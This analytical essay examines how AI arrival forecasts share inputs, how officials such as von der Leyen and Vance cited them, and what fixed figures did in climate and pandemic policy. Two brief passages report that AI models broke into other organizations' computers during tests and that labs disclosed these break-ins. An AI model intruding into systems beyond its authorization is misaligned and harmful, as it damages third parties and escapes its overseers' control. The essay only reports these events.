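Many current forecasts depend on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon for 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models have improved faster.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends the trend with a doubling time of 170 days and projects that AI would handle month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years. That takes between eight and nine doublings, so adding one month to the doubling time would delay the result by almost nine months. Every other forecast that extends the same trend would also be delayed, even if it uses a different success rate.

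Forecasts that share an input can still give different dates, so the shared input can be hard to spot from the dates alone. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have usually been years apart because the two disagreed about how far AI still had to go. In early 2026, both men brought their forecasts forward by a similar amount because they were reading the same evidence. AI Futures Project's switch to METR's revised measurements was one of several reasons for the new dates.

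Forecasters can reasonably use METR's data, because ignoring the best available measurement would make their forecasts more independent but probably less accurate. However, agreement between forecasts based on that data is not evidence that the measurement is right. If METR's tasks are tidier than real work and so exaggerate what AI can do, every forecast that relies on them will tend to be too early.

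### Three methods and one forecaster

In an August 2026 update from AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo compared three ways of predicting when an Automated Coder would arrive. One used METR's time horizon, another used coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers), and the third used the leading AI company's revenue. He was struck that all three "independently" gave basically the same answer. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and he took the match as some reason for more confidence.

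He had a point, because the three methods use different data, and a flaw in METR's tasks wouldn't affect Anthropic's revenue. If one method had given 2028 and another 2045, he would have had good reason to be less sure.

But the methods have much in common. Each one only sets how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computing power and research. Kokotajlo also chose the thresholds himself, and there is little evidence to guide the choice, particularly for revenue. Someone who already expects 2028 may find a revenue threshold that produces 2028 more natural than one that produces 2035, even without doing the arithmetic.

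The forecasters at AI Futures Project tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Lifland did see the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his own inputs for uplift.

Some inputs came partly from colleagues. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the excess of uplift over 1 was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. In the simple version of the uplift method, this choice delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by about six months (4.2 doublings take 21 months at five months each, and 15 at 3.6). The deference may well have improved the forecast, but it also means that agreement among Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt about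 uplift doesn't count as three separate opinions.

Kokotajlo also adjusted the schedule of *AI 2027* to match the slower pace of real events. The adjusted schedule has an Automated Coder arriving in 2027 or early 2028, which he called another interesting convergence. This method adds new evidence about how fast AI has moved, but Kokotajlo helped write the original schedule. If the errors of all four methods had a correlation of 0.5, together they would provide as much information as 1.6 independent methods.

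The other two authors were more cautious about the shared model. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent. Adjustments like these are the right response to a shared source of error, because running more methods through the same model can't reveal its flaws.

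### What happens when people see each other's answers

In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw nothing, while others saw the group's average or everyone's individual answers. Students who saw information about other people's answers gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become meaningfully more accurate.

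Suppose, for example, that AGI will arrive in 2035, and three forecasters predict 2030, 2040 and 2050. After comparing their forecasts, they change them to 2037, 2040 and 2043.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 2040 | 2040 |
| Average error of one forecaster | 8.3 years | 5 years |
| Gap between earliest and latest | 20 years | 6 years |
| Does the range include 2035? | Yes | No |

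After the discussion, the typical forecaster is closer to the truth, so an official who consults just one of the three is better off. But the range of the original answers would give an official a much better idea of how uncertain the date is.

Seeing other people's answers can also make a group more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that groups improved when each member saw a few others' answers and every answer was seen by the same number of people. When the whole group could see one person's answer, the others moved toward it, whether or not it was right. Debate about AI timelines is probably closer to the second case, because a few forecasts are far better known than the rest.

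The best evidence that forecasters can resist this pull is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's minds. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, it ran from June to October and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The experts' median probability that economic growth would exceed 15 percent a year by 2100 was 19 percent, and the superforecasters' was 2.75 percent.

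The two results are consistent because the students in Zurich were guessing at facts they had no opinion about, while the tournament's participants already had arguments and reputations. Newly appointed advisers are probably more like the students.

The gap between the tournament's two camps doesn't make its 169 forecasts independent. The experts had read much of the same literature, and superforecasters tend to start from past frequencies. If errors had a correlation of 0.6 within each camp and were unrelated between camps, each camp would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent forecasts, and the whole tournament to about 3.3.

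The tournament's questions also overlapped with Cotra's model because they measured progress in algorithms by efficiency on ImageNet, the image-recognition test used in the study that had misled Cotra. More accurate answers could not have revealed that ImageNet was a poor guide to the most advanced AI.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers on hardware, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, which then gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' direct answers implied even later dates, so they evidently disagreed with the model as well as its inputs. This kind of disagreement is useful because people who distrust a model are less likely to share its mistakes.

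### Telling copying from learning

Two forecasts may agree because of anchoring, justified deference to an expert, or shared evidence. Anchoring adds no information. Deference can improve the later forecast, but the expert's opinion should count only once. Shared evidence should also count once, though two people who interpret it separately provide some check on the interpretation.

People with similar views may also end up in the same field. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. Karnofsky agreed with critics who found the discussion too "small, homogeneous and insular", though he didn't think governments and donors should wait for a larger field.

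The most useful test is to collect estimates before forecasters see one another's. The Delphi method does this by having experts answer separately, showing them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and letting them revise. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* recommends that researchers use it more widely. If four advisers privately write 2029, 2033, 2040 and 2052, and all say about 2032 after a briefing, the first set shows how uncertain they were. Whoever runs the exercise should keep both sets and ask each adviser what changed their mind, because an adviser who can point to a new fact or argument has probably learned something.

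Answering privately stops the advisers from influencing one another in the room, but all four may have read *AI 2027* the week before. Published forecasters can no longer give a blind first estimate, but they can still give two figures, an independent impression and a final view that takes other people's views into account. An analyst combining several forecasts should average the impressions, because the final views already take one another into account. In practice, people can't fully forget what they have heard. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update first placed himself somewhere between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his own numbers more closely and found that he was close to Lifland on both milestones.

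An official could also ask each forecaster how their date would change if a particular input were different, for example if METR's doubling time were really ten months. If every date in a briefing becomes years later, the forecasts are different readings of the same trend and are not independent.

It also helps to see how people respond when a forecaster they may have relied on revises an estimate. Someone who held 2050 out of deference to Cotra should have reconsidered when she moved to 2040, but someone who had anchored on 2050 might not have noticed. Lifland's median fell from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, a month before Cotra's announcement. He attributed the change to badly underestimating how quickly AI would improve on two tests, one in mathematics, so it looks like a response to evidence.

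Finally, forecasts whose outcomes are now known give some idea of r. Superforecasters and AI experts have both underestimated recent AI progress, superforecasters by more, so their errors were in the same direction even though the two groups disagree sharply about the rest of the century.

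## Following a figure into speeches, hearings and strategy documents

Officials who use an AI forecast rarely name the forecaster, so anyone who wants to judge the figure has to trace it. The first step is to find the official's exact words in the published text, rather than in a news report, and record the figure, any range, the period covered, the predicted event, and the source given. The next step is to find that source and do the same, and so on back to the person or calculation that produced the number.

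If a speech gives a figure without a range, the entry for the range should be "none", even if the likely source had one, because the speech is where the range was lost. A matching number doesn't prove that a forecast is the source, since round dates such as 2050 appear in many unrelated forecasts.

### Von der Leyen's two dates

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). Negotiators had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90 percent of it in advance. Less than 4 percent was flexible, or under €48 billion of about €1.2 trillion. To show how quickly things change, she said that during those negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that "we" now expected this to happen the following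 year.

The speech gives two dates, and only the word "around" suggests a range. It doesn't define "approach human reasoning" or cite a source, and "we" could mean the Commission, the negotiators or people in general.

Her argument depended only on the point that technology forecasts change a lot, which she made in her next sentence, so it didn't need a date. A firm date of 2026 even weakens it slightly, since the next budget starts in 2028 and officials could plan for a technology due two years earlier.

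The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited the professional knowledge of its staff, the scientific literature and four people: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

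A list of names doesn't show that any of those people expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. The best match is probably Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, but that described far more capable AI. Bengio's earlier figures are a poor match, because in 2023 he gave AI an even chance of reaching human level within a decade, though by 2025 he may have expected it sooner.

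The Commission's list of sources may not show where the speechwriter got the claim. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL traced at least one link in the Commission's answer to ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission replied that its staff use AI under human oversight. A link found through a chatbot can lead to a good source, but it raises the possibility that someone looked for support after the request arrived. In that case, the list shows only how the Commission defended the claim.

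### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories, and a week later there were more than 200. The letter, quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), calls the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and says she relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose claims it describes as marketing driven by profit and ideology.

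The letter leaves out Bengio, the only one of the four who wasn't a chief executive with an obvious financial interest in high expectations. Including him would have weakened the charge that the Commission had only repeated company marketing, though it would not have supplied the missing evidence for 2026. The letter also faults the executives' statements for lacking "formal proof", a standard that no AI forecast can meet, including a forecast of 2050.

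A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said it meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the speech, because "approach" can mean something short of human level. But von der Leyen had said what "we expect" and when, while the reply includes no expectation or date, which makes it easier to defend than her claim.

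### Where the 2050 came from

Most of the criticism concerned "next year", although the earlier forecast of 2050 had no source either. L'Indipendente's account of the Commission's answer mentions none. Since von der Leyen was describing what people thought during the negotiations, the obvious evidence would be a Commission paper from 2019 or 2020 that gives the 2050 date.

Some forecasts from outside the Commission are plausible sources. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave about 2050, and the survey of AI researchers that Holden Karnofsky used in 2021 gave about 2060. Both concerned much more demanding milestones, such as AI that transforms the world economy or outperforms people at every task. Someone may have had one of these forecasts in mind, or may just have remembered that human-level AI used to seem a generation away.

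If 2050 did come from a source like these, the speech exaggerated the change by comparing a median for a demanding milestone with an early date, perhaps a company's, for a vaguer one. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, and the forecast from surveys of AI researchers moved from about 2060, in the survey Karnofsky used, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Those are shifts of 10 and 13 years, compared with 24 in the speech. Von der Leyen was right that forecasts had shortened, and a shift of a decade would have supported her case for flexibility nearly as well.

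Some people reporting the dispute changed the claim further. L'Indipendente puts the sentence in quotation marks, but its Italian has AI "reaching" human reasoning ability and omits "around" before 2050. The headline of Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, uses the word "superintelligence", which doesn't appear in the speech. The summary posted by saubeidl, in *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, presents the 2050 date, for which she gave no source, as a scientific consensus that she had contradicted.

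| Version | Date | What is supposed to happen | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, May 2025 | "Around 2050", now "next year" | AI approaches human reasoning | None |
| Commission's answer to the ICCL | No separate source for 2050 | The same claim | Staff knowledge, literature, four people |
| Open letter, November 2025 | Both dates, quoted | AI is "nearing" human reasoning | Three chief executives |
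| Commission's reply to the letter | None | Progress is faster than older forecasts suggested | Unnamed older forecasts |
| MLex | Next year | AI reaches human-level reasoning | Chief executives' marketing |
| L'Indipendente | 2050, now next year | AI reaches human reasoning ability | The same four people |
| Headline of Combs | None | Superintelligence | None |
| saubeidl | 2026, or not before 2050 | AI equals human intelligence | "Scientific consensus", for 2050 |

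No version gives a range or a probability. The milestone changes more than the dates do, and "approach" easily becomes "reach" because the original was so vague.

### A badly sourced date can still be right

The letter called the Commission's statement "unscientific" and "inaccurate", which are separate criticisms. The first is about how the Commission arrived at the statement, and the evidence for it is strong because the speech cited nothing and the later answer relied heavily on people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. The second is about what would happen in 2026, which had not begun when the letter came out.

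In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI models also broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organizations. The disclosure came days after OpenAI made one about its own models. But AI did not become able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

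Von der Leyen set no test for approaching human reasoning, so nobody can settle what she meant by it. Her date was about right if she meant that AI would match or beat specialists on some very hard problems. But she may have meant that AI would reason as reliably as people do across ordinary professional work, and that hasn't happened, with 2026 nearly over.

Whether a forecast comes true doesn't change how well it was sourced. An official who repeats a seller's forecast may turn out to be right, but the public couldn't have known that in advance from what she told them. The seller's financial interest doesn't show that the forecast is wrong either, since company leaders have a fairly good record on short-term forecasts.

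### Vance and *AI 2027*

On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published Ross Douthat's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*. The headline above the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), is a question about whether the forecast for 2027 is "Total A.I. Domination". Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 at the time, so the headline presented the scenario's year as his forecast.

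Soon afterwards Douthat interviewed J. D. Vance, the American vice president, who said he had read *AI 2027*, according to the newsletter Faster, Please! When asked about pausing AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance didn't dismiss the idea but worried that China would carry on. Some readers concluded that the scenario had failed to persuade him, while others were impressed that a vice president would consider a pause at all.

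Reading a scenario doesn't commit anyone to its date, so the tracing form for Vance has an entry under "source" but none under "figure". People have still used his interest to vouch for the work. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2027* as read by millions, including Vance, when they present a newer scenario by the same authors, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

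Vance's unease about AI had not obviously changed the administration's policy by September 2026. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports his worries about some uses of AI and contrasts his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres. Similarly, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* describes Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, as taking scenarios like *AI 2027* seriously while still favouring managed competition with China, a fairly conventional policy.

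### Official warnings without a percentage

While chairing the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan gave her p(doom) as 15 percent. The figure can be traced in one step because it was her own estimate, but the term "p(doom)" doesn't specify a time period or what outcome counts as doom.

Von der Leyen had already raised the same danger without a number in her September 2023 State of the Union address, when she quoted the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 2023 warning about extinction. The statement contains no percentage or date, so later speakers had no figure to repeat without its conditions. This also leaves skeptics with nothing to test, since someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign the statement.

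A strategy document can predict progress towards AGI without giving a date. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who had both signed the open letter, quote this line in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* and object to it as well. Their objection is fair in that any improvement in AI would count as a move "towards" AGI, so the prediction can't fail. But the Commission's claim is much weaker than saying that AGI will arrive in a given year.

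A more recent figure is still given as a range. On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the special envoy for industrial AI, presented a strategic plan with von der Leyen in Brussels. Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, reports ten measures with a horizon of 2030, under a headline that calls the next 12 to 18 months critical. That period ends between late November 2027 and the end of May 2028. It sounds like a deadline for European action, so it shouldn't go into a list of AGI forecasts, though someone who already expects AGI in 2027 might easily read it as a forecast. Anyone who quotes it later should also say what Europe is supposed to lose by missing it.

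### Whether the figures changed any decisions

If a figure changed a decision, drafts written after officials heard it should differ from earlier ones, and a large revision to the forecast should make officials reconsider. If the figure only supported a decision already made, the plan should predate it and remain in place without it. If officials ignored the figure, they may remember hearing it, but their budgets, staffing and legal texts should look the same as those of officials who never heard it.

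Von der Leyen seems to have used the dates to support a decision already made. In the same speech she described the new budget's structure and its planned competitiveness fund, and also cited the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, floods and an earthquake as reasons for flexibility. Two months later, *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* presented a €2 trillion proposal for 2028 to 2034 as "more flexible". Euronews' *Von der Leyen launches hugely increased €2 trillion EU budget* (2025) explained the flexibility as a way to cope with unforeseen crises. The strongest evidence is the Commission's reply to the scientists, which dropped "next year" but kept the conclusion that plans must stay flexible.

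A belief that human-like AI was imminent could still have influenced how much of the money went to AI. Drafts of the competitiveness fund from before and after officials saw the forecast would help show whether it did, especially if a calculation in them used the forecast date.

Shrishak and Birhane see a larger effect, connecting speculation about AGI to the Commission's own generative AI tool, which will cost about €7 million over three years, and to the EU's aim of tripling data centre capacity in five to seven years. They also mention nearly €200 million in cloud contracts, but the Commission paid that between 2020 and 2024, so the 2025 speech can't have caused it. The AI tool and the data centre target could follow from a belief in imminent AGI, or from the hope that AI will save staff time and that Europe can depend less on foreign computing. Their explanation would be supported by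 an internal assessment showing that the Commission used an expected AGI date to set the data centre target.

The public evidence is consistent with Vance and Sullivan having each noticed a forecast without changing course. It can't rule out private effects. For example, Vance might have requested a briefing because of *AI 2027*. Records of what he asked for before and after reading it would be better evidence of its influence than his saying that he had read it.

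Officials also respond to what AI has already done, which makes it harder to trace their statements to a forecast. In May 2026 the Commission met Anthropic about its Mythos model because the model could find critical security flaws, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. In September von der Leyen called for the world to "pace the frontier" because of frontier models' disruptive potential, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* that she planned to bring the leading American labs together to discuss the risks. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models, and company leaders were also calling for a slowdown.

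Forecasts may have mattered even here, since someone who had read *AI 2027* might take a break-in by AI agents more seriously. But timing can mislead in both directions. The Commission added 38 people to its AI Office just as the July break-ins became public, although it must have started recruiting them well before then.

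## What fixed figures did in climate and pandemic policy

Officials have used AI forecasts for only a few years, which is too short a time to see how a fixed figure affects policy in the long run. Climate negotiators have worked with a fixed figure for decades, and pandemic planners have worked with several and applied them in the outbreaks of 2009 and 2020.

### Climate sensitivity: the same numbers with a new meaning

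In 1979 a group led by Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but gave no probability that the true value was in that range. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range but called it "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66 percent. A reader comparing the two reports would see the same numbers and might miss that the second made a much more definite claim.

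In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues studied the estimated range for climate sensitivity, which had stayed the same for nearly 20 years. They called it an "anchoring device", meaning a number that holds different groups together, not the psychological effect. As Lahn recounts, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each one and seeing how much it warmed. Scientists who wrote assessments for governments then used it as shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented the range to the first UN climate conference as one of the scientists' main messages. Policymakers took climate sensitivity to be a measurable property of the planet, and their interest gave scientists a new reason to measure it more precisely.

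Modellers could therefore see the range as an open question while negotiators saw it as an established fact, and the two groups could work together without agreeing on exactly what it meant.

Even the definition of climate sensitivity varied. Charney's group held ice sheets and vegetation fixed and asked how much a model would warm by the time it reached equilibrium. Many later estimates instead extrapolate from the first 150 years after a simulated jump in carbon dioxide. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues suspect in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* that vague definitions made some estimates appear to conflict when they didn't.

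Scientists may have kept the range for reasons other than habit. The evidence was hard to combine, and the best newer estimates fall well inside the 1979 range, so Charney's group seems to have done a good job.

### What narrowed the range

In 2020 Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence on climate sensitivity: the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming, the temperature record since industrialization, and the climates of the distant past. A sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of them. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C was how much the planet cooled in the last ice age. The IPCC narrowed its own range the following year. According to its *AR6 WGI Headline Statements*, it relied on the same broad types of evidence.

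| Year and source | Climate sensitivity | Stated chance that the true value is in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, Charney's group | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None |
| 2007, IPCC | 2 to 4.5 °C | At least 66% |
| 2013, IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | At least 66% |
| 2020, Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6 to 3.9 °C | 66% |
| 2021, IPCC | 2.5 to 4 °C | At least 66% |
| 2021, IPCC | 2 to 5 °C | At least 90% |

The width of the "likely" range halved between 2013 and 2021, from 3 degrees to 1.5. Sherwood and colleagues attribute their own narrower range partly to agreement between three largely independent kinds of evidence. They also looked for shared errors, because scientists use climate models to interpret all three kinds, and a flaw in the models could distort every result in the same direction.

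A rough calculation shows why the width matters. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is

S × log₂(C / 280),

where S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration in parts per million, and 280 is roughly the level before industrialization. To keep this warming to 2 °C, the concentration could reach about 705 if S is 1.5, but only about 380 if S is 4.5. The 2021 range narrows the answer to between about 395 and 490. The concentration is already above 420, so at the upper end of either range it is too high.

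Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty would save an average of $10 trillion, if governments made the best possible use of the information.

### A limit people chose and a deadline nobody set

Governments chose the 2 °C target, although it looks like another scientific estimate. In 1992 they agreed in a UN treaty to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate, without specifying how much warming was dangerous. The European Union adopted the 2 °C target in 1996, and the UN did so in 2010. Lahn notes that people often describe the target as scientific, although the IPCC has never endorsed any temperature as the point where danger begins. Scientists can estimate the damage at 2 °C, but it is a political question how much damage is acceptable and at what cost.

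The 2 °C target still gave governments and campaigners something definite to argue about. Developing countries and activists who thought it was unsafe asked for 1 or 1.5 °C instead, so both sides kept using the same measure. In 2015 the Paris Agreement added 1.5 °C as a more ambitious goal.

People can also overlook a choice built into a technical number. To add up emissions of different greenhouse gases, officials convert each into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Some gases leave the air much sooner than others, so the result depends on how many years the calculation covers. The IPCC's first report offered three periods "as candidates for discussion". According to Lahn, policymakers soon treated the conversion as an unambiguous fact and used it to calculate emission allowances and carbon prices.

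The "12 years" deadline came from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. In scenarios that limit warming to about that level, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Journalists subtracted 2018 from 2030 and reported that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people feared that the world would end in 12 years without action on climate change.

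The year 2030 was only a milestone on the way to a chosen target. For 2 °C, emissions in the same report fell by about a quarter by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070. The report named no year after which cutting emissions would be pointless. In 2019, Myles Allen, who helped write the report, asked people to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030, because climate change was already doing harm and every half degree mattered. A false deadline can make people act sooner, but anyone who believes it has less reason to keep trying once the date passes.

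### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

Before 2009, British officials planned for a flu pandemic with a "reasonable worst case" of about 750,000 deaths. They assumed that half of the country's 60 million people would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die. In a planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials acknowledged that combining these figures could mislead, because such high rates of illness and death were relatively unlikely to occur together, but they advised planners to use the total anyway.

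Combining even a few worst cases produces a very improbable scenario. If three independent factors each have a one in ten chance of being as bad as a plan assumes, the chance that all three are that bad is one in 1,000.

Swine flu reached Britain in April 2009. Hine (2010), who led the independent review *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, explains that the early modelling was unreliable because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. Many of those infected had no symptoms, and many other people were already immune. On 16 July the government issued a new worst case of 65,000 deaths. According to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*, about 30 people had died by then.

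Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, took great care to tell journalists that the figure of 65,000 deaths was for planning, not a prediction. Some reported it that way, but the impression spread that the government was predicting that many deaths.

In the worst case, 30 percent of the UK's roughly 62 million people would fall ill and 65,000 would die, or about 0.35 percent of those who fell ill. On 22 October, the UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for planners* (2009) lowered the worst case to 12 percent falling ill and 1,000 further deaths, or about 0.013 percent of those who fell ill. The worst-case death toll had fallen by more than 98 percent in 14 weeks, mainly because the virus was far less deadly than officials had feared. By 18 March 2010, Britain had recorded 457 deaths.

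A worst case should nearly always be higher than what happens, so the low death toll doesn't show that 65,000 was a bad one. It would have been bad if the evidence in July had already ruled out anything close to 65,000 deaths. But the public couldn't judge that, because officials gave no indication of how unlikely an outcome worse than the scenario was, as the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) admits.

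After the first wave, modellers had enough data to forecast the second very accurately. The government never used those forecasts publicly because it was still concentrating on its planning figures, so people kept hearing about the worst case instead.

Hine's interviewees generally agreed that the phrase "reasonable worst case" was unhelpful because it makes a very unlikely event sound fairly likely. Members of Parliament had the same complaint, and their committee's chair wanted the public to hear about "most probable scenarios" as well (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011). The 2011 strategy acknowledged the misunderstanding but kept the phrase and the assumptions that half the population would fall ill and 2.5 percent of them would die.

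American officials had a similar problem with estimates of 90,000 swine flu deaths. *CDC leery of estimates about swine flu's toll* (Neergaard, 2009) reports that Thomas Frieden, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, expected far fewer deaths "if the virus doesn't change".

### Covid-19 and the 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, a study of how Covid-19 might spread in Great Britain and the United States. They simulated people mixing at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average and that 0.9 percent of infected people would die.

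The model projected that with no restrictions and no change in people's behaviour, 81 percent of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The death figures excluded extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. The researchers called this scenario unlikely in the same sentence that introduced it, and thought people would very probably become more careful even without government orders.

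The study also covered several other responses.

| Response in Great Britain | Deaths in the model |
|---|---|
| No restrictions and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing people over 70, for three to four months | About 250,000 |
| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| Isolation, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities | 12,000 to 53,000 |
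| All four general measures together | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The last three rows cover two years, and their ranges depend on how many intensive care cases trigger the restrictions. General distancing would be in force for at least two-thirds of that time. The inputs were also uncertain. If each infected person at first infected 2.0 others instead of 2.4, deaths with no response fell from 510,000 to 410,000, and with 2.6 they rose to 550,000. The plausible range for the death rate among infected people was 0.4 to 1.4 percent. If deaths are proportional to that rate, the 510,000 estimate becomes a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

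Many people heard only the forecast that assumed no response to the virus. The headline of Healthcare Purchasing News' *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of U.S. population* (2020) also gave the figure of 2.2 million American deaths but omitted that assumption. Oman Observer's *Sobering COVID-19 study prompted UK to toughen approach* said the outbreak could have killed that many "with no mitigating measures at all". It also reported the 250,000 deaths expected under the UK government's previous plan.

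The 250,000 figure was more relevant to the decision, because the government was planning to take some measures. The conclusion the researchers themselves considered most significant was that, even with the milder measures, hospitals would need at least eight times as many beds as they could provide. They had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, after new data doubled their estimate of the demand for intensive care. The study's most famous number was therefore probably not the main reason the advice changed.

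On 25 March Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told members of Parliament that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, found that one article had misrepresented a news report of this evidence. The news report had made clear that restrictions on movement were continuing. The 20,000 forecast assumed restrictions and the 510,000 forecast assumed none, so the difference between them does not show that Ferguson had changed his mind. The study had already estimated 8,700 to 39,000 deaths under the strictest combination of measures.

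### Why nobody can score the 510,000

A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts can be checked against the outcome only if nobody acts. Suppose one modeller predicts 500,000 deaths without restrictions and another predicts 100,000. The government imposes restrictions and 40,000 people die. The first modeller can say the restrictions saved 460,000 lives, and the second can say they saved 60,000. The death toll is consistent with both claims, so choosing between them requires a separate estimate of how many lives the restrictions saved, which comes from another model.

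A forecast becomes harder to test the more it persuades people to act. If the disaster then doesn't happen, no one can tell from that outcome alone whether the forecast was a false alarm, as critics can claim, or helped prevent the disaster, as supporters can claim.

Other parts of the work can still be tested. Antibody surveys can show how many people have caught a virus, which helps check the assumed death rate. Forecasts can also be scored when their conditions hold, as they roughly did for Ferguson's forecast of 20,000 deaths. That forecast was much too low: the United Kingdom passed 20,000 deaths before the end of April 2020, with the lockdown still in force, and passed 100,000 the following January. The higher forecast can't be scored because its conditions didn't hold.

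### What a fixed figure is good for, and what it costs

The best evidence that a fixed figure helped comes from planning for deaths. In May 2009 the English and Welsh regions were making progress on plans for 55,000 extra deaths, but had gaps in their plans for 210,000 to 315,000. By August every region had a plan for 65,000. Police, councils, hospitals and funeral directors had to prepare for an emergency of the same size, and a crematorium could not have worked out how much capacity to find from a range of a few hundred to 65,000 deaths. The members of Parliament who criticized the publicity also accepted that the figure was useful to the health service.

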